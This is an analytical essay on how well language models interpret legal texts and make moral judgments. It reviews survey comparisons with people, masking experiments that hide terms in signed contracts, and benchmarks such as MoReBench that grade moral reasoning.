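Suppose ten people say that the government may reasonably detain someone for 2, 5, 7, 7, 10, 10, 14, 14, 30 and 90 days. Q₁ is 7 and Q₃ is 14, so the upper limit is 24.5 days. The rule drops 30 and 90, the only answers that would allow detention for a month. Dropping them is sensible if they were typing errors, but not if the two people meant what they wrote.

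The researchers kept 219 human answers on the real detention question, compared with 247 on the pollution question. Most people gave short answers and nobody could answer less than zero days, so the trimming rule must mainly have removed people who would allow long detention. Their answers may have been the closest to the models'. Trimming therefore probably exaggerated the gap between the models and people on this question, but not by enough to explain a median of 90 days for the models against 10 for people.

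Trimming has the opposite effect on the comparison of spread. It narrows the human answers, which were more varied to begin with, and so makes people look more like models. On six questions, so many model answers were identical that Q₁ and Q₃ were equal, and the rule would have removed every other answer. The researchers used a looser limit there, which left in some stray model answers. Both choices shrink the measured difference in spread, which makes the finding that models vary less than people more secure.

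The researchers also discarded ranges and refusals, an exclusion that is less visible but may matter more. The prompt required a single number, so they would have dropped an answer such as "between 12 and 48 hours, depending on the repair," even though it describes a standard better than "24" does.

### When one answer replaces a dispute

If a chatbot tells every tenant who asks about reasonable notice that it means 24 hours, the standard may start to work as a rule that no legislature or court chose. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) calls this kind of risk "ambiguity collapse", which happens when a term has several legitimate readings and a model settles on one, bypassing the ways people normally argue about what the term should mean.

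Gur-Arieh and colleagues use *Snell* as an example. "Landscaping" could mean changing land for its looks, maintaining it for use or altering the environment more generally. A judge would ordinarily compare the readings and give reasons for choosing one, and the losing party could challenge those reasons on appeal. A judge who asks a chatbot assumes that there is one correct answer and that the chatbot can supply it. Critics of unstable answers mostly dispute the second assumption, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues dispute the first, so a perfectly stable model would not satisfy them. They also argue that when models apply a company's written principles, agreement between models could be more troubling than disagreement, because it creates an illusion of one correct reading. A judge who checks one chatbot against another faces the same problem.

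Judges and dictionaries also settle what words mean. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think models are different because a few systems answer enormous numbers of people, who often take the reply as final, and because nobody can appeal against it. The lack of appeal seems to matter most for courts, although a judge who publishes the chatbot's answer and explains why it is persuasive, as Newsom did, restores much of the ability to challenge it.

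The article is conceptual and doesn't measure how often collapse happens. The evidence from *Snell* is mixed, since Bard's answer was hedged, and so were about a third of the ChatGPT replies that Lee and Egbert collected. Some of the collapse happens because users and researchers insist on yes, no or a number. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model often has to pick one meaning to be useful, and a court has to pick one eventually. But a judge could first ask a model for the competing readings and the best argument for each.

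They also describe a system for moderating online content that gives a model several paraphrases of the same policy and sends the case to a person if the verdicts conflict. Like the similar safeguard based on Choi's paraphrases, it would miss any disputed case on which the model always gives the same verdict.

### Whose answers the models resemble

Disagreement also makes the average answer depend on which people are included. Patel and colleagues put each group's answers to the 25 questions on a common scale and measured how similar their pattern was to the models', with 1 meaning identical.

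| | Group closer to the models | Other group |
|---|---|---|
| Education | Bachelor's degree or higher: 0.706 | Less education: 0.687 |
| Ethnicity | White: 0.702 | Non-white: 0.686 |
| Age | 45 and over: 0.706 | 18 to 44: 0.691 |
| Gender | Men: 0.702 | Women: 0.695 |

These differences are small. The largest is for education. A random set of answers from the more educated group would resemble the models more than a random set from the less educated group about 57 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference. The researchers' significance tests use thousands of simulated sets of answers as data, so they provide little evidence about whether the result would hold up with new participants. Only about 65 of the people who gave reasonable amounts were not white. The groups of people differed detectably from each other on only three of the 25 questions, so there were few questions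 on which a model could clearly match one group better than another. The pattern is worth testing in a larger sample, but it is weak evidence about Americans in general.

People can also differ in legal training. Jaeger had 1,046 lay people judge negligence cases in five experiments that stated the cost of a precaution, the probability of harm and the size of the loss. Suppose a precaution costs $1,000. In one case, skipping it creates a 1 percent chance of a $50,000 loss, and in another a 50 percent chance of a $1,000 loss. The expected loss in both cases is $500, which is less than the precaution costs, so skipping it was reasonable under Learned Hand's formula. Jaeger's results suggest that lay people would judge the second case more harshly, because probability influenced them more than it should under the formula. Probability had this extra influence even when Jaeger told participants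 what a cost-benefit analysis recommended.

The participants also judged carelessness to be worse when the precaution was worth its cost. That makes it more plausible that the models in Arbel's negligence study reflected a real human sensitivity to cost, as Arbel suggested, but it doesn't show that they were as sensitive to cost as people are.

Jaeger compared lay people with a formula rather than with judges, and scholars dispute how closely judges follow that formula. Legal experts also differed in the war-crimes experiment, where law students followed precedent but federal judges didn't, so a model could score well against one group and badly against the other.

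The right baseline therefore depends on whose judgment the law relies on. Jurors usually decide whether care was reasonable, which favours a lay sample, but a survey of people answering alone is only a rough guide to what a jury would decide after hearing witnesses, receiving instructions and arguing with each other. For an advertisement aimed at teenagers, the natural baseline is teenagers. For a technical term in a contract between two shipping companies, it is people in the shipping trade. Lawyers can help establish what a binding precedent requires, but a poll of them doesn't decide it.

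### Moral values outside the West

Nearly all the human answers described so far come from the United States or Europe. *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (Aliah Zewail and three co-authors, March 2026) tested whether models can estimate moral values elsewhere. In the human data, 90,802 people in 48 countries rated statements from 1 to 5 on a questionnaire covering six values: care, equality, proportionality (fair reward for merit), loyalty, authority and purity. The researchers weighted the answers to match each country's mix of ages and sexes.

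According to Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI’s moral compass*, they asked versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o how the average person in each country would answer, ten times per question, and collected 103,680 responses. They also ran similar tests on Llama and Gemini models. To measure the overall error for a country, they took the difference between the model's estimate m and the human average h for each of the six values and combined them:

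distance = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₆ − h₆)²].

A model that was half a point off on every value would have a distance of about 1.2. The distances were largest for countries in the Middle East and Sub-Saharan Africa. The models overestimated how much people in the United States, Canada and Australia care about moral values overall, and underestimated it for people in Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia.

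The models still underestimated the values of non-Western populations when prompted in local languages. The team surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries where English is not the main language, using translated questionnaires, and prompted the models in the same languages. A second questionnaire, based on a different theory of morality and used in 63 countries, showed the same pattern.

The main survey was online, so its participants may be better educated and more connected to the rest of the world than other people in their countries. People in some countries also choose the top of a rating scale more readily than people in others, whatever the question. Part of the models' error may therefore reflect how people fill in questionnaires rather than what they value. The GPT models in the study are also old, so someone should repeat it with those from 2026.

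A model's own moral answers show a skew similar to the one in its estimates of another country's values. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) asked one model for moral judgments in several languages and compared its answers with large international surveys. The answers varied with the language but still matched Western countries best. Training a model outside the West may not be enough to change this, since *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) reports that American values persist in Chinese models.

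The skew matters most to courts outside the West. Nigerian courts, for example, also judge carelessness by what a reasonable person would do, and a chatbot's answers about what that person would do may be a poor guide to Nigerian opinion. American courts can't assume that the skew makes chatbots a good guide to American opinion, either. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) compared many models with a nationally representative sample and found that the more capable models differed more from the sample.

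## Testing interpretation against hidden contract terms

A contract is supposed to mean what its parties agreed to, and people surveyed about it years later weren't present for that agreement. Grimmelmann and colleagues argue that no experiment can show that a model has interpreted a legal text correctly, because "there is no accessible source of ground truth for legal meaning". Ground truth means an answer that researchers know to be right without relying on the models or people they are testing. Without it, an experiment can only measure whether a model agrees with something else, such as dictionaries, surveys or judges' opinions.

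Court decisions are a poor substitute for ground truth. Adam Unikowsky, an appellate lawyer, had Claude decide 37 US Supreme Court cases, and it reached the Court's result in 27. In the other ten, Unikowsky often found Claude's analysis more persuasive than the Court's. Grimmelmann and colleagues point out that he was then using his own judgment as the standard instead of the Court's.

The same criticism applies to the 2024 proposal by Arbel and Hoffman, which drew on decided contract cases. In *Contract MadLibs*, an August 2026 blog post, Hoffman accepts this criticism. If judges hold that "flood" includes man-made overflows, the ruling binds the parties, but it doesn't show that they meant the word that way.

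Arbel and Hoffman reply to the critics in *Generative Gap Filling*, also from August 2026. They take a signed contract, hide a term the parties had negotiated, describe an event that would trigger it, and ask readers to predict the term. The parties' own wording is the correct answer. The method, called masking, comes from machine learning, where developers train some models by hiding words in a text and checking the models' guesses.

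### A cancelled concert

One of the three main contracts is between a talent agency and the rapper Polo G, who was to perform in Europe for $40,000. In the invented dispute, the artist slips and gets hurt shortly before the concert and cancels, and the question is whether the agency still earns its commission.

Readers saw the whole contract except for one sentence. Just before the gap, the contract says that the agency has met its obligations once it brokers a deal with the concert's promoter. The hidden sentence gives the agency its commission even if the show never happens, unless the agency's own gross negligence is the reason. Readers chose from four answers, in random order:

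- no, because without a show there is no fee to take a commission from
- no, because a medical emergency cancels all payment obligations
- yes, the full commission
- yes, but only part of it

The third answer is correct. Readers who chose it got a second question, about when the agency would lose its commission. The correct answer was serious misconduct or extreme carelessness.

Another part of the contract nearly gives away the first answer: "A cancellation does not affect the right of Agency to Commission." A reader who noticed this could rule out both "no" answers and have a 50 percent chance of guessing correctly. Only 32.2 percent of laypeople chose correctly, compared with 25 percent expected by chance, so most of them probably missed the sentence or its importance. The leading models scored above 90 percent. Some of that gap must reflect the patience it takes to read a long contract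 for about $12 an hour, which isn't a constraint for models.

### Laypeople, lawyers and models

Across the three contracts, 465 laypeople were right 55 percent of the time and 48 lawyers and judges were right 59 percent of the time. The 77 law students scored between those two groups. Six models averaged 88 percent, ranging from 70 percent for GLM 5.1 to 100 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The differences between the groups of people were small enough to be chance, but the models' lead over all of them was too large to be.

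Lawyers did worse than laypeople on one contract, between a bottle maker and a tea company. The tea company forecast that it would need an extra 110,000 bottles, then refused to take them after the maker had produced them and stored them for months. The hidden clause let the maker charge for stock it held because of an order or a forecast, once the stock was obsolete or more than three months old. Hoffman reports that 61.6 percent of laypeople got this right, compared with 37.5 percent of lawyers. Most of the lawyers who got it wrong thought the tea company owed money only for signed purchase orders, which is probably the usual arrangement in the industry but not what these parties had agreed.

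This contract also shows a weakness in the scoring. Two of the four answers said that the tea company must pay, one because the maker had relied on the forecast and the other because the bottles had been stored for so long. The hidden clause seems to require both a forecast (or an order) and either long storage or obsolescence, but only the answer about the forecast counted as correct. Arbel and Hoffman call the other answer tempting and argue that the forecast is what matters, because it caused the maker to produce the bottles. They may be right, but their argument is itself an interpretation of the clause. The hidden clause shows what the parties wrote, but somebody still has to decide what it means before marking the answers. The method is therefore the best response to the critics when the hidden term is plain, as it is in the concert contract.

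The models were also much weaker on the details. In 84 runs, they correctly said that the tea company had to pay for the bottles, but they never chose the right price. In 81 of those runs, they chose the price listed at the start of the contract, although the hidden clause let the maker charge current prices, or the cost of raw materials plus storage. Across all three contracts, models answered both questions correctly 54 percent of the time and people about 26 percent. Guessing would get both right 6.25 percent of the time.

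### A wider test on recent contracts

Three contracts are too few to support a general claim, so Arbel and Hoffman repeated the test on 119 commercial contracts from US securities filings, nearly all from 2025 and 2026. The same six models recovered the hidden term 87 percent of the time. They did best on standard documents such as promissory notes (98 percent) and worst on heavily negotiated terms such as indemnification (61 percent), which determines who pays if a third party sues.

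This test also deals well with the worry that models had memorised the contracts. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 finished training in August 2025, and 112 of the 119 contracts were filed later. On those 112, GPT-5.4 was right 91.1 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 88.4 percent, the same as their overall rates. Lawyers copy from old contracts, though, so a model may have seen nearly the same clause in an earlier deal. For a court, this is less of a problem than memorising the answers to a psychology experiment, because knowing what such contracts usually say is a legitimate part of reading one. Still, this copying makes it important to find out how much the models learned from the contract itself.

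### How much came from the text

Several tests bear on this. The table gives the models' results.

| Test | Correct | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Three contracts, as signed | 88% | 25% |
| Three contracts, withheld from the model | 68% | 25% |
| Three contracts, rewritten to favour the other side | 60% | 25% |
| 119 contracts, hidden term follows the usual default | 93.6% | 25% |
| 119 contracts, hidden term departs from the default | 59.8% | 25% |
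| Hard yes-or-no disputes, contract withheld | 26% | 50% |
| Hard yes-or-no disputes, contract supplied | 49% | 50% |

When Arbel and Hoffman withheld the contracts, the models saw only the title, the dispute and the possible answers, but were still right 68 percent of the time. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about deals and one third from the particular text. They don't publish a formula, but the estimate fits the share of above-chance accuracy that remained without the contract:

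(68 − 25) / (88 − 25) = 43 / 63 = 0.68.

This average combines very different cases. On the concert contract, accuracy without the text fell almost to chance, so nearly all of the models' success came from reading the contract. On the bottle contract and the third one, a law firm's fee agreement with an injured worker, the models did just as well without the text. A different choice of contracts could easily have produced a different split. The "general expectations" also include any clues in the question and the four answers.

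Arbel and Hoffman tested that last possibility with yes-or-no questions about who should win disputes over 145 other contracts. In an early set of 60, models were right 76 percent of the time from the description of the dispute alone and 82 percent with the contract. They then picked out hard disputes, counting a dispute as hard for one model if the other two mostly got it wrong without the contract. Supplying the contract raised accuracy on these from 26 to 49 percent, about the same as random guessing. When they tried to identify hard disputes in advance, the contract showed no reliable extra benefit.

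The result for the rewritten contracts is difficult to interpret. With a model's help, the researchers reversed each deal, so that a contract favouring the buyer now favoured the seller, but kept the questions and answers the same. *Generative Gap Filling* treats the 60 percent result as the models' accuracy on unusual deals, which implies that each reversed contract had a new right answer. But Hoffman describes the models as switching to incorrect predictions, which implies that the original answer still counted as right. If so, the models kept the original answer 60 percent of the time even though the deal had been reversed. Either way, no real parties negotiated the reversed contracts, so this test lacks the ground truth that makes the other tests valuable.

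The best evidence that models use the text comes from the unusual terms in the 119 contracts. Judging from the published percentages, about 22 of the hidden terms departed from the usual legal or market default. A model that only recited the standard term would have got almost all of these wrong, but the six models were right 59.8 percent of the time. Arbel and Hoffman treat this as suggestive, because a model decided which terms were unusual. They also say the models beat every group of people on such deals, but they report no human answers for the 119 contracts. The 59.8 percent is barely above the lawyers' 59 percent, which came from three other contracts.

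The models tended to fail on the same contracts. All six missed the same five, and the hidden term in each of those five reversed a standard one. One such term let a company sublicense its rights to anyone without asking the licensor. All six models gave the same answer on 89 of the 119 contracts and were right on 87 of those, so when they agreed, they were usually right. But the two exceptions were both unusual deals, where a judge would most want a second opinion.

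The test is also multiple choice, and recognising the right term among four is easier than drafting it, as Hoffman acknowledges. He and Arbel didn't use free answers because marking them would bring back the arguments about interpretation that the method is meant to avoid. That is a fair reason, but a court filling a gap has no list of four answers that includes the parties' own term. Somebody, probably one of the parties' lawyers, would have to write the list.

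### From hidden terms to missing ones

In the experiment, the researchers removed a term that the parties had written, whereas a real gap occurs where the parties never wrote one. Arbel and Hoffman distinguish three reasons for such gaps. The parties may have agreed on the point but thought it not worth writing down, they may never have considered it, or they may have disagreed and left it open to save the deal.

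Their method best matches the first situation. It approximates the second reasonably well if the parties would have agreed had they thought about the point. It is of little use in the third, because the parties had no shared intention to recover, and a model that supplies a term gives one side something it failed to win in the negotiations. Nobody has counted how many disputes fall into each situation, but Arbel and Hoffman guess that the first two account for most live disputes.

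Missing terms may also be easier or harder to predict than hidden ones. Parties tend to write down what isn't obvious, which should make written terms harder to guess. But a written term often leaves traces elsewhere, like the sentence about cancellation in the concert contract. Lawsuits may also involve unusually hard gaps, since parties who can predict the result tend to settle.

Another difference, which may be more important, is that the experiment told readers a clause was missing, so they knew the parties had dealt with the subject. In the bottle contract, the gap came under the heading "Inventory". A judge facing a real gap knows only that the contract is silent, and might conclude that the buyer never agreed to pay for anything it hadn't ordered. The lawyers' answer was wrong about the hidden clause but might have been right if the contract had never contained one, so the 88 percent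 figure can't be applied to real gaps.

Contracts that the parties later amended would provide a closer test. Researchers could give a model the original contract, which did not cover some event, and ask it to predict the term the parties later added. The match would still be imperfect, because their bargaining power may have changed, but the original text would contain no traces of a deleted clause.

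### Choosing the model in advance

A court could treat a model's prediction as evidence that both sides may challenge. But each side could then try several models and present the most favourable answer. Arbel and Hoffman propose that parties prevent this by agreeing, before any dispute arises, to a "choice of model" clause that names the model and the procedure for questioning it. Contracts already name the law that governs them, and some name the dictionary to use for disputed words.

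Grimmelmann and colleagues objected to an earlier version of this idea. Small differences in wording can change a model's answer, so the parties would have to agree on the details of the question, many of which depend on the particular dispute. If they can foresee the dispute in that much detail, they could settle it in the contract instead.

Arbel and Hoffman's best reply is that the parties can run the model before signing, have it suggest events they hadn't considered, and write a term for any gap where they dislike its prediction. If both leave a gap alone because they are content with the prediction, a court has a good reason to enforce that prediction. But one party may dislike it and keep quiet for fear of losing the deal. That party's silence wouldn't show agreement, and a court would have to look into how the parties drafted the contract to tell the two cases apart.

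Model updates are a more practical problem. Under the rule that Arbel and Hoffman favour, a clause that names a model without a version would also cover later versions, so the prediction at trial might differ from the one the parties saw. Parties could avoid this by specifying a fixed version, ideally of an open model so that they can keep a copy.

Courts might also object if an arbitrator relies too much on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* describes an apparently novel Canadian decision that set aside an arbitrator's award for this reason. A court would presumably be less likely to set aside an award if both parties had asked for the model's reading in their contract.

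### Wills, treaties and statutes

Arbel and Hoffman suggest that masking could also test interpretations of wills, treaties, patents and perhaps statutes. It best suits documents whose legal interpretation depends on what their authors wanted. Wills fit this description, but a gift to an old friend may be unrelated to anything else in the will, so even an excellent reader might fail to predict it. Treaties are negotiated, like commercial contracts, but diplomats often leave terms vague because they disagree, so there may be no agreement for a model to recover.

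Statutes are the hardest case because judges disagree about the aim of interpreting them, while contract lawyers broadly agree that the aim is to give effect to what the parties intended. A model could predict a hidden section of a statute very well and still be a poor guide for a judge who goes by ordinary meaning.

The same difference separates these experiments from *Snell*, where the question was what a word in the policy covered. Many insurance policies define their key terms, so researchers could adapt masking to this question by hiding a definition, describing a loss and asking a model whether the policy covers it. They could then compare the model's answer with the hidden definition, and use a survey about the same policy to test whether the answer matches what policyholders would have understood.

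## Grading the reasoning instead of the verdict

Even when researchers know the right answer, a model can reach it for bad reasons. On the bottle contract, models picked the hidden term just as well without seeing the contract, so a correct pick was no evidence that they had read it. Some philosophers and computer scientists therefore want to grade how a model reaches its verdict. They would check whether it notices the facts that matter, weighs them sensibly and recognises what information it lacks.

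Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, argue that reasonable people disagree about most moral problems that are at all complex, so a majority's answer can't serve as the truth. They instead expect a model to give verdicts within an acceptable range, justify them, treat similar cases alike and make only reasonable mistakes. Of the 69 papers they surveyed on the moral abilities of language models, all but one tested verdicts, and 52 compared the models' judgments with a reference such as the answers of paid online workers. Only 27 graded the quality of the reasoning, and three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information.

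### Competence and its imitation

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, 2026, *Nature*) proposes tests for "moral competence". UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, explains the term with help from Joshua May, a philosopher there and a co-author of the paper. A model performs well if it gives morally appropriate answers, but it is competent only if it bases those answers on morally relevant considerations.

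Grading a model's reasoning is hard partly because a model can imitate moral reasoning without being competent at it. Its training data includes the standard moral test questions and what experts have written about them. Haas and colleagues therefore want new questions whose expected answers a model can't simply guess. In one of their examples, artificial insemination makes a man his own child's half-brother, as would happen if his father donated the sperm. The case resembles incest, but no relatives have had sex. A model that condemned it with the usual arguments against incest would be responding to that resemblance. A competent model's answer might instead address whether everyone consented and what the child will be told.

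Another difficulty is that many considerations bear on a moral decision, and which ones matter depends on the situation. Suppose someone lies to their spouse on a Monday about where they have been. Most people will excuse the lie if it protects a surprise party, but moving it to Tuesday makes no moral difference. Haas and colleagues propose making many such changes to each question, some relevant and some not, and repeating it in different wordings and answer formats. These tests resemble those that Sauter and Schirmer and others have run on changed dilemmas. They use the pattern of a model's verdicts as evidence of its reasons, so a persuasive explanation earns no credit.

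The last problem is moral pluralism, since norms differ between cultures and between areas of life. Haas and colleagues don't think a clever test can solve this, and suggest that developing evaluations for particular cultures may take a joint global effort. Stanford's course slides *Moral evaluations* quote a student who asked how anyone would define a culturally acceptable range of answers, and what would happen when people disagreed about it. The problem is easier for courts than for philosophers, because a judge in South Dakota, for example, only has to apply the law that binds that state's courts.

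May doesn't believe current AI systems have moral competence, but thinks future ones might. The article proposes a way to find out, but doesn't settle the question with new experiments.

### Five abilities, two sets of stories

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) graded the reasoning itself. Members of the public and six language models (GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3) each read a vignette and answered five questions: which features matter morally, how much weight each deserves, why it matters, what overall judgment follows, and what further information would help. Another 590 people then compared answers in pairs and chose the better one for each ability being tested.

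The researchers converted these choices into a score for each model, β, with the public's answers fixed at zero. The probability that an assessor prefers the model's answer to the public's is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β)).

A β of 0.33, which was GPT-4o's score for identifying relevant features, gives a probability of 58 percent.

The first experiment used 12 vignettes from published collections. For the second, the researchers took 12 scenarios from an unpublished collection and removed morally loaded words that might hint at an answer. In a longer version from 2025, they also say they deliberately included irrelevant details. The table converts their scores for identifying relevant features into probabilities of beating the public's answer. A dash means they found no clear difference.

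| Model | Published vignettes | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | – |
| o1 | 56% | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – |

The results for weighing the features were similar. Three models beat the public on the published vignettes, and two did worse than the public on the new scenarios. For giving reasons and for reaching a conclusion, one model beat the public in the first experiment, and none differed clearly from the public in the second.

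Kilov and colleagues conclude that standard vignettes make the task much easier for models by highlighting what matters. That is plausible, but the irrelevant details may explain only part of the drop, because the two experiments differed in other ways. The new scenarios were unpublished, so models couldn't have memorised them. They also described different events, and most of the assessors lived in Britain, while those in the first experiment were mostly North American.

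Adding distractions to the same cases is a cleaner test, and in their later study of 1,000 cases, Kilov and colleagues found that newer models still listed much the same features. Seth Lazar, who worked on both studies, writes in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (2026) that the 12-case dataset was too small. Models' verdicts may be less steady than their lists. Irrelevant emotional stories shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30 percent in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), according to Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*

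The human answers were also unusually strong, because the researchers picked the best of several answers from the public for each vignette but used each model's first answer. A model that lost narrowly to the selected answer might still have beaten a typical person.

The second experiment also included professional philosophers, whose answers did no better than the public's on any of the five abilities. Training in moral philosophy may not help much with everyday dilemmas, or it may help but the assessors, who were members of the public, couldn't tell.

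### What nobody has told the model

Kilov and colleagues don't report any model doing worse than the public at naming missing information. Four of the six models did better than the public on the published vignettes. Gemini 1.5 Flash did better than the public on the new scenarios, although it was among the worst at identifying the relevant features that were present.

This is encouraging, but everyone in the study was asked what else they would want to know. A judge or a tenant who consults a chatbot will rarely ask that. A model that is good at listing missing facts on request could still give a confident verdict without them when nobody asks.

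The difference matters in law because a single missing fact can decide a case. Suppose the description of Steve's insurance claim left out whether the GPS was in the car. The answer "covered" would then rest on an unstated assumption that it was. A long list of questions wouldn't be much better, since it could include irrelevant ones about Steve's age or the colour of the car. A useful answer would identify the GPS's location as the missing fact that matters and explain how the result depends on it.

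A judge also can't leave a case undecided because the evidence is incomplete. The law gives one side the burden of proving each disputed fact, and that side loses the point if the fact stays unknown. So "I need more information" is a good reply from an adviser before trial, but at judgment the model should also work out who loses if the information is never found. Kilov and colleagues left out legal questions to avoid mixing moral assessment with other kinds, so their study can't show whether models can do this.

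### Twenty-three thousand criteria

A choice between two answers shows which one people prefer but not what either left out. *MoReBench* (2025, revised June 2026), a benchmark by Chiu, Lee and colleagues, uses checklists instead. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy, nearly two thirds of them with doctorates, wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 scenarios, and a second expert reviewed each checklist. In one scenario, a friend has cooked an unappealing meal to show they care. In another, an AI research agent could bend the reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

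One criterion Zhu and Lazar give as an example is that the answer "explicitly enumerates the stakeholders affected". Each criterion has a weight from +3, for something critically important, to −3, for a critical fault. An answer that meets every positive criterion and no negative one scores 100, and an answer that does the reverse scores 0.

Take an invented checklist with three criteria: the answer names everyone affected (+2), explains why one person's interests outweigh another's (+3), and recommends something illegal (−3). An answer that names everyone and recommends nothing illegal, but never explains the weighing, earns the first and last weights out of a total of 8:

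100 × (2 + 3) / 8 = 62.5.

An empty response would score 37.5 on this checklist because it recommends nothing illegal. Fewer than one in ten of the benchmark's real criteria have negative weights, so an empty response would score poorly on the benchmark as a whole. Still, avoiding a fault is easier than making a good point, which may partly explain why models did best on avoiding harm.

The main results come from the intermediate reasoning that 14 models wrote before their final answers. The models included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1. OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120b checked whether the reasoning met each criterion.

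| What the criteria cover | Average share satisfied |
|---|---|
| Avoiding illegal or harmful advice | 81.1% |
| Setting out the reasoning clearly | 53.6% |
| Identifying the relevant considerations | 52.7% |
| Helping the person choose what to do | 50.1% |
| Weighing the considerations against each other | 47.9% |

In one scenario about AI chess tutors, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed that students who rely on the tutor may stop thinking for themselves and so do worse in their next tournament. GPT-5 mini made that connection. Comparing only the verdicts could miss this sort of failure, because both models could have given the same advice.

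The ranking of the models is less informative. The open Qwen3 models came first on weighing considerations and the closed Gemini 2.5 Pro came last, at 26.9 percent, but some of that gap may arise because open models show all of their reasoning, while developers of closed models tend to release only a summary. Smaller models beat the largest one in every family for which the researchers compared sizes. Chiu and colleagues suggest that small models write out steps that large ones take without writing them down.

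To stop models from earning points by writing more, the researchers also report a second score:

corrected score = score × 1,000 / average length in characters.

The correction for length is severe. A model that scores 75 with 3,000 characters drops to 25, below one that scores 30 with 1,000. Short answers may suit a chatbot, but few lawyers would cut a judgment's mark by two-thirds because it was three times as long as another.

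### Whose checklist?

Zhu and Lazar object that a score of 60 or 70 means little unless we know how people would do on the same task. *MoReBench* partly answers this with short essays that experts wrote for 30 of the scenarios. The best essays for one choice averaged 0.53, and the best for the opposite choice averaged 0.55, so the checklists don't seem to favour a particular conclusion. Both averages are well below the maximum of 1, so an imperfect score isn't in itself a sign of poor reasoning.

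Zhu and Lazar also had models write checklists for 100 of the dilemmas. The checklists from Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 84 to 89 percent of what the experts' checklists contained, while the same models' ordinary answers covered 68 to 72 percent. The models could evidently identify many considerations that they left out of their ordinary answers.

Zhu and Lazar also argue that many of the experts' criteria were too specific, although the instructions had asked for points that most good answers would include. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote 44 percent of the criteria to make them more general. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

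That rise is weaker evidence of good reasoning than it looks. After the rewriting, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0, slightly more than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Moral reasoning may no longer depend much on a model's ability, but it seems more likely that the new criteria are so general that almost any competent-sounding answer meets them. That matters in law, where a specific detail that a general answer would skip often decides a case.

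Experts may also disagree about what belongs on a checklist. When Chiu and colleagues had two experts grade the same answers, their kappa was 0.75, which is good agreement about whether an answer meets a given criterion but doesn't measure whether two experts would have written the same criteria. One expert wrote each checklist and another edited it, so there are no independent checklists for the same dilemma to compare. Without that comparison, a low score could mean that the model missed something important or that the checklist reflects one philosopher's interests.

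### Good reasons and good writing

Graders may also reward fluent writing. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that differences in style between the human and model answers may have influenced their assessors, and Lazar now writes that length and style often sway such choices. On average, about 73 percent of assessors agreed on which of two answers was better, but with around ten people judging each pair, coin tosses would have produced an average majority of a little over 60 percent. Having a model rewrite the human answers in its own style, as Kilov and colleagues suggest, would remove much of the influence of style.

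Using a model as the grader is cheaper, but the grader must be able to identify what matters in order to judge whether another model has done so. Kilov and colleagues compare this to having students "mark each other's homework". A checklist makes grading easier because the grader only has to look for points that an expert has already chosen. But an answer can mention a consideration without using it, and a grader working through a checklist may still give credit for it.

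A more basic objection is that the written reasons may not have produced the verdict. None of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed tested this. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) studied the reasons models give in trolley problems. According to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, they found that models appealed more to duties when they reasoned before a verdict, and more to consequences when they explained it afterwards. Both accounts could be accurate, because reasoning first might change the basis for the verdict. Still, a court shouldn't assume that an explanation it requests afterwards describes how the model decided.

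Another reason for caution is that *MoReBench* found only a weak relationship, across 14 models, between the quality of the intermediate reasoning and the quality of the final answer. The correlation was 0.21, or 0.47 after correcting for length, and either could be due to chance with so few models.

Researchers can test stated reasons by changing the facts they depend on. If a model blames a homeowner because of the ice on the doorstep, it should usually blame the homeowner less in a version of the case without ice. Snoswell and colleagues add that a reason is valuable only if whoever gives it would treat it as equally binding in similar cases. Lazar says current models can easily justify either side of a problem, and thinks the better test is whether a model's judgments make sense together.

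Lazar's team tried this with 100 series of seven statements, each more desirable than the last. An invented example would be saving one person, then two, then five. They had the model choose between each statement and unrelated alternatives 20 times, and checked whether it chose the more desirable statements more often. The best models scored 70 to 80 percent for coherence, compared with 10 percent for a model that had only learned to predict text. The choices were artificial, but if a model failed this test, there would be little reason to expect it to apply its reasons in one case to the next.

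### When a court has to explain itself

Legal practice strengthens the case for grading reasoning. American judges who decide a case without a jury generally have to explain their findings, and appeal courts publish reasons that later courts follow. Suppose two draft judgments both find that installing a trampoline is landscaping, one because the work reshaped the ground and the other because anything in a garden counts. The parties get the same result, but under the second judgment's reasoning, an insurance policy for landscaping would also cover delivering a barbecue to a garden.

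The law can also supply a checklist more easily than ethics can. South Dakota's "most significant relationship" test, for example, lists the links to each state that a court should consider. Researchers could grade whether a model considers each link and explains how much weight it deserves, without first deciding which state's law should apply.

Courts also have less reason than philosophers to care what went on inside the decision-maker. An appeal court checks whether a judge's stated reasons support the result, and it can often uphold a correct result for a reason the judge never gave. The war-crimes experiment suggested that judges' written reasons may omit what influenced their decisions. A model's explanation could therefore be useful in court even if the model wrote it after reaching its verdict, as long as the explanation was sound and the model followed it in later cases.

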